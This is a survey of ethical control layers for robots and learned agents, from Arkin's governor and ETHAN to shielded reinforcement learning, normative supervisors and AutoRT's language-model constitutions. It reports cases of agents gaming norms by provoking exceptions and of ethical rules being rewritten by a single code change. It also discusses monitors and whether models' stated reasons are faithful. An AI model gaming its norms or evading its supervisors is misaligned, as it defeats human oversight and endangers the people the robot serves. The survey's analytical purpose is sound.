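A third component, the ethical adaptor, changes the robot after something has gone wrong. It uses a number, which Arkin and his colleagues call guilt, that rises when the robot violates its constraints or when a person criticises it. Once guilt passes preset thresholds, the robot loses some abilities, such as access to certain weapons. This mechanism therefore changes the option set in response to experience, but only by making it smaller. In Arkin's account, turning unethical actions into ethical ones is closer to the governor's job, though Nallur attributes it to the adaptor.

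In the conclusion of his original report, Arkin called the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). His group later built a prototype of the governor and developed the adaptor, but ethical behavioral control seems to have received much less attention.

### Plans with ethical labels

ETHAN, which Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster built in 2016, puts no limits on what the planner may propose and relies on the ethical labels attached to each plan. Under the rule Dennis gives for comparing two plans, a plan that violates a principle is worse than one that violates none. If both plans violate principles, ETHAN sets aside those they both violate, and the plan with the most serious remaining violation is worse. If their most serious remaining violations are equally serious, the plan with more violations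 is worse.

In one of her examples, an unmanned aircraft at an airport has three plans:

| Plan | What it would damage or put at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The aircraft itself and airport hardware |
| Turn right | The aircraft itself and people |
| Continue | A manned aircraft |

Turning left and turning right both damage the aircraft, so comparing them means weighing damage to hardware against harm to people, and left is better. A collision with a manned aircraft is more serious than damage to equipment, so left is also better than continuing, and the aircraft turns left.

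An inspector can read the labels and the order of seriousness, but can't tell from them whether the labels are correct. If the planner had not detected the people on the right, the plan to turn right would have carried only one label, damage to the aircraft. ETHAN would have ranked it above turning left, which also damages hardware, and the aircraft would have headed for the people. The planner's builders have to make it recognise every kind of harm on the list, which may be harder than writing the list.

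The labels also don't show why there were three plans. Dennis writes that one way the team varied the model during verification was to change which plans were available. The checker showed that the aircraft landed on a road only if no field was available. But in such a model, "available" means on the agent's list of plans. If a real planner overlooked a field, the aircraft could land on a road beside it without violating the verified property.

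### Whether normal operation is ethical by default

ETHAN's ethical reasoning is for exceptional circumstances. Dennis and Fisher explain that its designers assumed that normal operation was ethical by default, because testing or verification would already have guaranteed the right properties. In exceptional circumstances, the aircraft might need planning or learning methods that are much harder to verify, and ETHAN would check what those methods proposed.

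The assumption is reasonable for aircraft because ordinary flight has detailed written rules, and engineers can check a program against them before take-off. The assumption also keeps ethical comparisons out of routine decisions, most of which don't need them. Dennis and Fisher expect most everyday situations to involve at most one ethical consideration. They give the example of answering the front door, where none of the options has any particular ethical significance.

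It is less convincing for a robot in a home. A robot fetching a beer while a toddler heads for the stairs is operating normally. Its route is clear and its plan is working, so a system that starts ethical reasoning only when the robot's plans fail would not start it here. Even answering the door can matter ethically if the owner is hiding from the person outside.

Testing might not reveal the problem either. Tests of normal operation can show that the robot doesn't hit anyone on the way to the fridge, but they won't show that it ignores falling toddlers unless somebody thinks to test for that. The designers therefore need to define "exceptional" by what is happening to people as well as to the robot. The 2019 NAO robot did this for one kind of danger, by calling its planner when a person was about to get too close to a hazard.

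Dennis distinguishes "constraint-based" ethical systems, which assume that only some of a system's reasoning involves ethics, from "global" ones, which treat every decision as an ethical decision. ETHAN is constraint-based. A global system wouldn't have to decide when a situation becomes exceptional, but it would have to do ethical reasoning about even routine actions, such as going to the fridge.

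### Evidential reasoners that propose actions

The central arbiter that Dennis and Fisher proposed gets its information from several specialised modules, called evidential reasoners, because concerns such as safety, privacy and dignity need different kinds of evidence. A simulation can predict that somebody will fall into a hole, but it is much less useful for judging whether the robot is interfering with that person's freedom. Dennis and Fisher left open whether the reasoners could also suggest new options.

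*Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI*, by Rafael Cardoso and colleagues, presents a framework in which reasoners produce the options. When the system needs an ethical decision, an execution agent requests a suggestion from every reasoner. Each returns one action, and an arbiter selects from these.

The first case study is a simulated inspection of a radioactive site. A person walks round a grid to visit a set of places, and a robot tries to keep them out of cells with low, medium or high radiation. The safety reasoner can suggest moving towards the person, warning them or staying put. The autonomy reasoner can suggest staying put or moving away, and it gives these more weight when the robot has been close to the person for more than three steps in a row, which the program counts as annoying.

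The arbiter multiplies each suggestion's score by a weight for the reasoner that sent it. Suppose the robot has moved away from a person who is still annoyed and is beside a high-radiation cell. The safety reasoner suggests going back and the autonomy reasoner suggests staying put, each with a score of 3. With the published weights of 1.2 for safety and 1 for autonomy, going back wins by 3.6 to 3. With equal weights the scores would tie, and the result would depend on which suggestion the arbiter read first, because it replaces its current best action only when it finds a higher score.

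Cardoso and colleagues ran the simulation for 200 steps with each of several pairs of weights. Giving autonomy more weight made the person more likely to enter radioactive cells, including the most dangerous ones when autonomy alone determined the robot's choices. Giving safety more weight annoyed the person more but didn't reduce their exposure, because warnings already scored highly enough to be chosen. Developers can use results like these to choose weights, but these results come from one simulated person in one small grid.

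This design makes the origin of each option much clearer than the first NAO robot did. Every action arrives with the name of the concern behind it, and the rules that produced it are in readable code. The option set contains only each reasoner's favourite action, however, which could exclude a good compromise. In this made-up example, the robot has a loudspeaker:

| Action | Safety score | Autonomy score | Total |
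|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the person | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stay away | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Call out from a distance | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Calling out has the highest total, but neither reasoner would suggest it, so the arbiter would have to choose between going to the person and staying away. If reasoner *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, scores actions with *u*ᵢ and suggests action *a*ᵢ, the arbiter finds the largest *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ). It never adds up *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*a*) across all the reasoners for a single action *a*. Letting each reasoner submit several actions and score the others' suggestions would fix this, but would require more messages and computation.

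In the second case study, a smart home detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. Each of its four reasoners can suggest only one action: telling the authorities (legal), speaking to the teenager (privacy), telling the parents (safety) or logging the event (reliability). Each marks its suggestion "yes", "no" or "maybe". In the published run, the system had not detected smoking before, so only the privacy reasoner marked its suggestion "yes", and the home warned the teenager. The four actions are easy to inspect, but someone had to choose them in advance, and none of them offers the teenager help to quit smoking.

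A different form of ETHAN's assumption about normal operation also applies here. The developer decides which actions need ethical reasoning, and the execution agent doesn't consult the reasoners about the rest.

### How a missing option changes a moral judgement

Some ethical tests depend on which other options are available. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe software that applies several ethical principles to the same situation. A modeller first lists the available options, their consequences, what causes what, what the robot intends and how good or bad each consequence is. The software then works out which options each principle permits.

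One of their examples is a care robot trying to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It could tell him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't. The lie gives him a false belief, worth −1, but the belief motivates him to exercise and he becomes healthy, worth +5. If the robot doesn't lie, he stays unhealthy, worth −5.

Lindner and colleagues include only those two options. The table adds a third, honest encouragement, on the assumption that it works just as well:

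| Principle | Is lying permitted when the alternative is to do nothing? | Is it permitted when honest encouragement would also work? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: choose the highest total | Yes, 4 against −5 | No, 4 against 5 |
| Pareto: reject an option if another is better in some respect and worse in none | Yes | No |
| Double effect: never use a bad consequence as a means to a good one | No | No |

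Under the first two principles, whether the lie is permissible depends on how it compares with the alternatives, so a generator that leaves out honest encouragement can make lying permissible. The principle of double effect forbids the lie whatever the alternatives, because the false belief is the means of making Mr Smith healthy. A designer who doesn't trust the generator therefore has some reason to include such a principle, although it wouldn't supply the missing honest option.

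Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot whose principles conflict could hesitate and ask people what they think is right. That would be a useful extra option in the two-option version of the Mr Smith case, where the principles conflict.

The list of options is part of the published model, where an inspector can find it. But building the model takes work. Nallur objects that a person has to do this beforehand and that the robot can't revise the model in light of new information.

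### Testing a whole plan

HERA judges single actions. Lindner, Nebel and Robert Mattmüller later worked on extending such judgements to plans, which are sequences of actions. Judging whole plans matters because a step that looks bad by itself may make a good outcome possible.

An example from Dennis's talk has the right ingredients. A smart home can turn on its lights and tell people to evacuate. Having the lights on is worth −1, people leaving the house is worth −1 and people being safe is worth 10. People leave only if they can see, and during a fire they are safe only if they leave. Suppose there is a fire at night, and that being able to see has no value in itself. The calculation below applies her numbers to a two-step plan:

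| Step | What changes | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Fire, darkness and people indoors | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | Lights on (−1) | −1 |
| Tell people to evacuate | People leave (−1) and are safe (+10) | 8 |

If the home evaluated one action at a time, it would reject the lights because they bring the total below zero. Telling people to evacuate in the dark would achieve nothing. The complete plan is worth 8, but the home would never put it together this way.

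A planner that applies ethical rules while it builds a plan must therefore separate the rules it can safely apply early from those it can't. If a rule forbids lying outright, the planner can save time by discarding a partial plan as soon as it contains a lie, because no later step can remove the lie. It can apply a rule about total consequences only when the plan is complete, unless it allows for what later steps could add. Here they could add up to 10, so a partial total of −1 doesn't justify discarding the plan.

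Other principles could reject even the complete plan. Dennis describes double effect as requiring a positive total and no intended negative consequences. The home turns on the lights so that people can leave, and has them leave so that they will be safe. The lights being on and people leaving are both negative consequences that the home intends, so the plan fails the test despite its total of 8. This fits her title for the example, "The Smart Home that would not evacuate".

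Designers could respond by having the robot's values change in an emergency. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues propose that an ethical reasoner take in information about its context in logical form. Dennis represents a change of context as a pair ⟨φ, *f*⟩. When the condition φ is true, the function *f* updates the ethical rules or values. For the evacuation plan, φ could be "there is a fire", and *f* would have to set the values of both the lights and leaving to zero. If it changed only one, the other would still be an intended negative consequence.

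Umberto Grandi, Emiliano Lorini and colleagues propose a planning language in which values can describe a whole course of events. It uses temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "eventually". Values are ranked, and a lower one matters only when two plans satisfy the higher ones equally well. In a home, the highest value might be that whenever there is a fire, everyone is eventually outside. That value could lead a planner to look for an evacuation plan even if nobody had written one.

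Ethical planning of this kind makes the generator's ethics more explicit than the other designs do. The values are part of the planner's input, and changing them can change which plans it produces. In ETHAN, by contrast, changing the order of seriousness affects which plan the agent picks but not the list of plans it receives.

The planner can still combine only the actions in its model. If the home could also call the fire brigade but no one had included that action, the planner would never propose it, whatever values it was given. Searching also takes time. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans, and the planner must rule out all the others to show that one is the best. Planners have ways to avoid checking every plan, but a robot with a second to stop somebody falling may still have to choose from a short list.

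### Would fewer options have stopped the aggressive robot?

Explicit ethical rules are also easy to alter. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, as described earlier, Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of the scoring code to make a helpful robot competitive or aggressive. A more restrictive generator might have limited the damage, and the published scoring rules make it possible to work out roughly how. Nobody has run these versions:

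| Options besides doing nothing | Helpful robot | Competitive robot | Aggressive robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to or point at either button | Points to the correct button | Takes the correct button | Points to the wrong button |
| Walk to either button | Can at best block the wrong button | Takes the correct button | Lets the person make mistakes |
| Walk to either button or point to the correct one | Points to the correct button | Takes the correct button | Lets the person make mistakes |
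| Point to the correct button | Points to the correct button | Has no reason to move | Lets the person make mistakes |

Removing all pointing would have stopped the aggressive robot from misleading anyone, but it would also have kept the helpful robot from showing the person the right answer. The rule in the last row does better because it prevents both the misdirection and the competition without taking away anything the helpful robot needed in this game.

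The aggressive robot could still stand by while the person chose the wrong button. A restriction on its options could prevent this only if it also removed the option of doing nothing, but then the robot would have to act even when the person didn't need help.

The narrower list has other drawbacks. To propose pointing only to the correct button, the generator needs information about which button is correct, which only the evaluation module used in the original design. The robot also loses the ability to walk, which it might need outside this game if the person couldn't reach a button and wanted the robot to press it. A generator can safely leave out an option only if that option is harmful in every situation the robot will meet, and walking and pointing are both useful in some situations and harmful in others.

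The restriction also would not stop everyone who might want to alter the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield discuss three risks: a manufacturer might build in exploitative behaviour, a user or support engineer might choose bad settings, and a hacker might change the rules. A restrictive generator would help prevent bad settings if users could adjust only the scoring. But a manufacturer also controls the generator, and a hacker who can change the scoring can perhaps change the generator too.

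They consider hacking the most serious risk. Any robot can be vulnerable to it, but they argue that explicitly ethical robots are especially vulnerable because a few rules govern their actions. Keeping these rules in a separate layer, rather than spreading them through the behaviours or the planner, gives an inspector less to check but also leaves an attacker less to change.

In the 2016 preprint of their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield advocated ethical robots, provided that legislation and governance prevented misuse. By the published version, they seriously doubted that it was wise to put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance. Their experiment shows that the rules are easy to alter once somebody has access to the code, but not how likely anyone is to get that access, or how the resulting harm would compare with the harm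 from robots that never consider a rescue.

### Ethics in the operating system

In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (2015), Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord argue that ethical control will be dangerously brittle unless it is built in at a lower level, in the robot's operating system. They contrast two possible futures. In one, engineers add safeguards only to the software modules that seem obviously dangerous. In the other, every high-level module must go through an ethical substrate, a layer of the operating system, to reach the robot's sensors and motors.

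An ethical check in the operating system would address a weakness in all the designs above. An ethical planner is no use if another module can drive the motors without going through it, and engineers may add such a module years after the planner's designers have left. The operating system check would apply to old and new modules, including those that their developers thought had nothing to do with ethics, so designers wouldn't have to assume that normal operation is ethical by default.

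The main difficulty is that an operating system normally handles commands at a low level. "Raise the left arm" might be part of pointing to the right button, pointing to the wrong one or hitting somebody. To tell these apart, the substrate needs information about the module's goal and what is happening around the robot. If the modules declare their purposes, the substrate depends on accurate labels, as ETHAN does. If the substrate must infer those purposes, it becomes much larger and harder to verify.

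Requiring every command to pass a check also doesn't ensure that any module proposes a rescue. The operating system could help by giving the substrate obligations as well as prohibitions, so that it could request a plan from the modules when somebody was in danger. At least one module would still need to be able to produce that plan.

Protecting the substrate from tampering raises a similar choice. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a robot could authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server. In the preprint, a robot that failed this check would shut down, but in the published version it would carry on without explicit ethical behaviour. A robot that carried on this way couldn't use corrupted rules to mislead anyone, but it wouldn't leave its errand to stop a person from walking into danger.

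## Ethical checks on learned controllers and language-model planners

Anyone who reads the code of the first NAO robot can find the lines that place three points on a person's path, but a learned generator has no such lines. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers, called parameters, and what leads the generator to propose one action over another may be spread across many of them. Its designers know what they trained it to do, but they often can't explain why it proposed a particular option.

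This makes the purpose test hard to use, because nobody chose the individual options. The value-change test still works, since an experimenter can alter a rule or a reward and see whether the options change. Several studies of learned generators have in effect done this, usually for other reasons.

### Shields before and after the choice

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that should earn as much reward as possible over time. If the designer rewards only speed, the agent may learn to act recklessly.

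Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, guard such an agent with a shield, which engineers compute beforehand from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the agent's surroundings. Let *A(s)* here be the actions that the designers have given the agent in situation *s*, and let *W* be the set of situations from which it can go on obeying the rule whatever the surroundings do. A preemptive shield offers the agent only the options

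*G(s)* = {*a* in *A(s)* : *a* always leads to a situation in *W*},

and the agent picks one of them. A post-posed shield lets the agent pick from all of *A(s)*. It then lets the choice through if that action always leads into *W*, and otherwise substitutes one that does.

With a preemptive shield, explicit rules produce the set of options and the learned policy chooses from it, which reverses the usual design. The learned policy generates the options under a post-posed shield, normally proposing one action at a time. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that it could submit a ranking instead, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe action.

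A shield can require an action as well as forbid one. In one example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to two litres flow in each second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, and makes the agent open it when the tank is nearly empty. A similar rule about people could force a robot to attempt a rescue, if its designers had included rescue among its possible actions.

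### How much of the check a learner absorbs

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train an agent under a post-posed shield, which replaces the agent's unsafe choices with safe ones. Neither guarantees that the agent will stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. In the first, the trainer punishes the agent for each unsafe choice, but such choices may still survive in the final policy. In the second, the trainer credits the unsafe choice with the reward that the safe substitute earned, so the agent has no reason to stop making it.

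Adding a shield only after training can hurt an agent's performance more than training with one. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares the two approaches on problems such as cruise control. Agents that train under a shield learn a nearly optimal strategy within its limits, while an agent that trains without one may learn an unsafe strategy that the shield then has to keep overriding. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that most post-posed shields intervene only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, which can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region.

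Norms are harder to write down than physical limits, such as those of a water tank, because they have exceptions and depend on how actions and situations are classified. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a normative supervisor built to handle both difficulties. The supervisor represents norms in a logic of obligations and permissions that allows exceptions, and uses a theorem prover to work out which actions comply in the current situation. It overrides the agent only when the agent's choice violates a norm, and it logs the violation. If no action complies, it looks for the least bad one.

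Neufeld and colleagues kept the supervisor separate from the agent so that people could change the norms without retraining the agent. But this separation means the agent can't consider the norms when it plans, or learn to avoid situations in which every action breaks one, as Neufeld (2024) explains in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*. A self-driving car might take a road that runs through private land, learn at the boundary that it may not enter, and have to turn back.

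Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the supervisor to train the agent. The supervisor checked each action during training, and the agent received a fixed penalty for any violation. The agent learned to put avoiding penalties ahead of its score, and Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty did not affect which policies counted as ethical.

The test was a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, on a grid of 5 by 3 squares with one ghost. Winning was worth 500 points and eating the ghost another 200, but the norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and eating the ghost counted as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 more, with the supervisor either on or off:

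| Agent | Supervisor during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without norms | Off | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Trained on the supervisor's verdicts | Off | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Trained without norms | On | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained on the supervisor's verdicts | On | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The agent trained on the verdicts learned much of the constraint, since it ate about a sixth as many ghosts as the ordinary agent. But without supervision it still ate one about every seven games, so the supervisor would still have needed to intervene. (The results don't include the number of interventions, which would be a more direct measure.) Adding the supervisor to the ordinary agent stopped it from eating ghosts but ruined its play. Combining the supervisor with the trained agent worked best, and the one ghost eaten in those 1,000 games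 was an accident that the supervisor couldn't prevent.

Neufeld also added a norm that permitted eating the ghost. With the supervisor off, the norm-trained agent then got results identical to the ordinary agent's. This amounts to a value-change test of the generator, and the generator passes because changing the norm used in training changed what the policy proposed. The agent also represents the value to some extent. It keeps separate estimates of its future score and future punishments, so an inspector could look up the estimated punishment for a given move, but not which norm is involved.

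This kind of training also loses some of the distinctions the supervisor can make. Suppose a delivery robot must not block a corridor and, if it does block one, must sound a warning. Neufeld found that training with a fixed punishment couldn't teach such fallback duties because it didn't distinguish between worse and better violations. Neufeld proposed counting the violations instead. The research news site AIhub describes a related framework, ordered normative restraining bolts, that treats each norm as a separate objective. An earlier version needed retraining whenever the norms changed and couldn't guarantee that the best policy would minimise violations.

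An agent may rarely trigger its supervisor without having absorbed the norms. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), describes a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game the norms, in some cases by bringing about the condition that cancels a norm. For example, a hypothetical robot may enter a bedroom only if somebody inside calls out. If it could earn a reward in there, it might learn to make a noise that startles people into calling. The supervisor would find no violation because each action complies, and the fault would lie in how the generator had learned to reach the exception.

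### AutoRT, with rules for proposing and for filtering

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives, called a prompt. As a robot's planner, it can propose tasks that no engineer listed in advance. Google DeepMind's AutoRT used language models to propose tasks for a fleet of robots in four office buildings. Over seven months, the robots collected 77,000 trials as training data for other robots.

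In *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), a model that handles images described each robot's surroundings and named five objects in them. A language model then proposed several tasks, such as wiping a table with a sponge. A second prompt instructed a language model to reject unsuitable tasks and assign the rest to a method of control, which could be a human operator. The robot attempted an accepted task chosen at random.

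The prompts for the generator and the evaluator contained the same "robot constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English. It included a modified version of Asimov's laws and safety rules against tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment. It also stated the robot's limits, such as having only one arm.

Ahn and colleagues measured the two contributions separately. They set up five scenes with things the robots shouldn't touch, including lifelike toy animals, and varied the prompts for proposing and filtering. The table gives the number of remaining tasks that were safe and feasible:

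| Filter | Proposals from a prompt designed to produce unsafe tasks | Proposals from a minimal prompt | Proposals from a prompt with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 49 (27%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Without the constitution | 11 of 43 (26%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| With the constitution | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

In the top row, adding the constitution to a minimal prompt raised the generator's proportion of acceptable proposals from 18% to 70% before any filter acted. AutoRT's generator therefore passes the value-change test. An inspector can read the rules that caused the change but not how the model turned them into tasks, and Ahn and colleagues warn that a model won't always follow its prompt.

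The counts are more revealing than the percentages. The highest percentage in the table, 87%, comes from the prompt designed to produce unsafe tasks, so someone who saw only the filtered percentages might conclude that this was the best generator. With the minimal prompt, the generator proposed 41 bad tasks and only nine good ones. The constitutional filter removed 35 of the bad tasks and kept eight of the good ones. With the constitution in both prompts, 25 good tasks remained.

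The filter also caught a smaller share of the bad tasks when the generator had followed the constitution, rejecting 10 of 15, compared with 34 of 36 when the prompt was deliberately unsafe. (The paper prints 26 of 39 instead of 10 of 15, which doesn't fit its other counts, though both fractions come to 67%.) The constitution may have already removed the obvious cases, or a task that gets past a set of rules once may be likely to get past the same rules again. With 15 tasks from five scenes, the difference could also be partly chance.

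The filter helped less in ordinary scenes. Of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsuitable, and the filter rejected 17 of these along with 28 suitable ones. The share of acceptable tasks rose only from 88% to 93%. All 14 unsuitable tasks that the filter missed were meant for human operators, who refused to do them.

None of these figures counts useful tasks that the model failed to propose. Such omissions hardly matter for a robot collecting data, which can always do another task instead. They would matter for a robot carer, because a rule against tasks involving people might stop it from proposing to block a toddler's way to the stairs.

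### Constitutions that come from accidents

A later Google DeepMind paper, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models can recognise a bad instruction. It introduces the ASIMOV Benchmark, a set of questions built partly from altered photographs of homes and offices and partly from American hospital reports of injuries. Each question in the main parts gives a situation and an instruction, and asks whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is the percentage of answers that match human judgements.

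They also used models to write constitutions. A model described how an ordinary scene could become dangerous and wrote a rule to prevent it, and the team combined thousands of these rules into constitutions of various lengths. To improve a rule, a model looked for a situation where the rule would give a bad result, then amended the rule to cover that situation. Amendments raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the highest score with a generated constitution was 84.3%.

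These scores measure how well an evaluator judges instructions that someone else has supplied. The benchmark includes harmful omissions, such as leaving a freshly mopped school hallway without putting up warning signs, but a question writer has already turned the omission into an instruction. That step is the hard part for a robot whose generator never proposes putting up signs.

Some of the generated rules do call for new actions. One constitution includes rules to share safety reminders and to activate emergency systems if a situation becomes unsafe. A yes-or-no question about someone else's instruction can't show whether a robot would act on rules like these. A better test would be to show the model the wet hallway, ask what the robot should do next, and count how often its answers mention a warning.

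The checking prompt comes close to this in one respect, because the model must also suggest a fix for any violation it finds. In the paper's example, the instruction is to leave a kitchen with the stove on, and the model suggests turning the stove off first. Like the 2019 NAO's ethical layer, the evaluator produces an option of its own, but only after finding fault with a proposal. The benchmark score covers only the verdict.

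Sermanet and colleagues propose putting a constitution in a separate "safety brain" that would check the main model's instructions before they reach the robot's body. They did not build the complete system. The design would be an ethical layer in the sense used here, with a language model as the evaluator and probably another as the generator.

### A governor that reads task descriptions

A 2026 design for robot arms uses a much smaller language model as the evaluator. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a model called DistilBERT on ETHICS, a dataset of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The governor receives a written description of the arm's next task, and the model estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score,

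*R* = 0.6 × *p* + 0.2 × *U* + 0.2 × *V*,

where *U* is 1 minus the probability of the more likely label and *V* is the variance of the two probabilities. If *R* is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a preset safe pose.

*U* and *V* depend only on *p*, because the model has just two labels, safe and unsafe, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. They therefore add no information about uncertainty, although the paper presents them as if they do. Under the paper's formula, *R* rises whenever *p* does, so comparing *R* with a threshold gives the same decisions as comparing *p* with a suitably adjusted threshold. In the published algorithm, the comparison of *R* with its threshold is the only symbolic part of the "neuro-symbolic" governor.

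The main test used 2,782 held-out descriptions. The model classified about 73% correctly, but it passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions. During training, its error on new examples grew from about 0.55 to 1.75 while its error on training examples fell almost to zero, which suggests that it was memorising them. The paper calls the governor a conservative safety filter, which is hard to reconcile with missing about a third of the unacceptable actions. It also reports that harmful tasks for a simulated arm consistently received high scores, but not how many tasks there were or what happened without the governor.

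The design assumes that each task comes with an accurate description that mentions whatever makes it dangerous. "Put the knife on the table" is harmless unless a child is reaching across the table, and the governor has no camera to detect the child. The paper acknowledges this and leaves physical hazards to other controllers. If a language model were the planner, it would write both the task and the description that the governor evaluated, so anything it overlooked would be missing from both. ETHAN similarly depended on its planner's labels.

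The governor also can't choose between tasks. It receives one at a time, and the only alternative it can impose is the safe pose, which won't help a person who needs the arm to lift something off their hand.

### Written reasons as evidence

Language models can at least write down reasons. AutoRT's filter had to give one whenever it rejected a task. The model that Sermanet and colleagues tested gave a reason for each verdict and cited the relevant rule in its constitution. For the stove, it wrote that an unattended flame is a fire hazard and cited a rule about fire or electrical hazards.

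This is a sensible explanation, but in the printed example it comes after the verdict. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the reason can't have influenced the verdict. It may still be accurate, if the consideration that produced the verdict also produced the reason. Sermanet and colleagues also had the model list desirable and undesirable instructions before it answered, and this guided reasoning improved its agreement with people. The improvement suggests that text written before the verdict affects it, though it doesn't show that the text includes everything that influenced the verdict.

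An investigator could test a cited rule by deleting it from the constitution and asking the model again. If the verdict changed, the rule probably mattered; if not, another rule or the model's training may have been enough to produce it. Sermanet and colleagues ran a broader version of this test, telling a model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution. Long, prescriptive constitutions held up better than short ones, which rely more on the values the model learned in training. When a constitution spells out less, more of the robot's ethics remains in the model's parameters, which nobody can read.

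Written reasons are weaker evidence about a generator, because the model gives them for tasks that somebody has already proposed. If asked why it never suggested a warning sign, the model would have to compose an answer afterwards, and it may never have considered a sign. AutoRT's comparison of prompts is better evidence of what shaped the proposals, because the proposals changed when the rules did. But it can show only the influence of rules that an experimenter thought to vary.

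Alcaraz doubts that anyone can reliably tell whether a system trained by trial and error favours some norms over others, or would deliberately break one. The thesis therefore uses a separate program, which reasons with explicit arguments, to decide whether a norm applies, and trains the agent on that program's judgements. People can read the arguments to see why the program judged that the agent had broken a norm, but they still can't see why the agent proposed the action.
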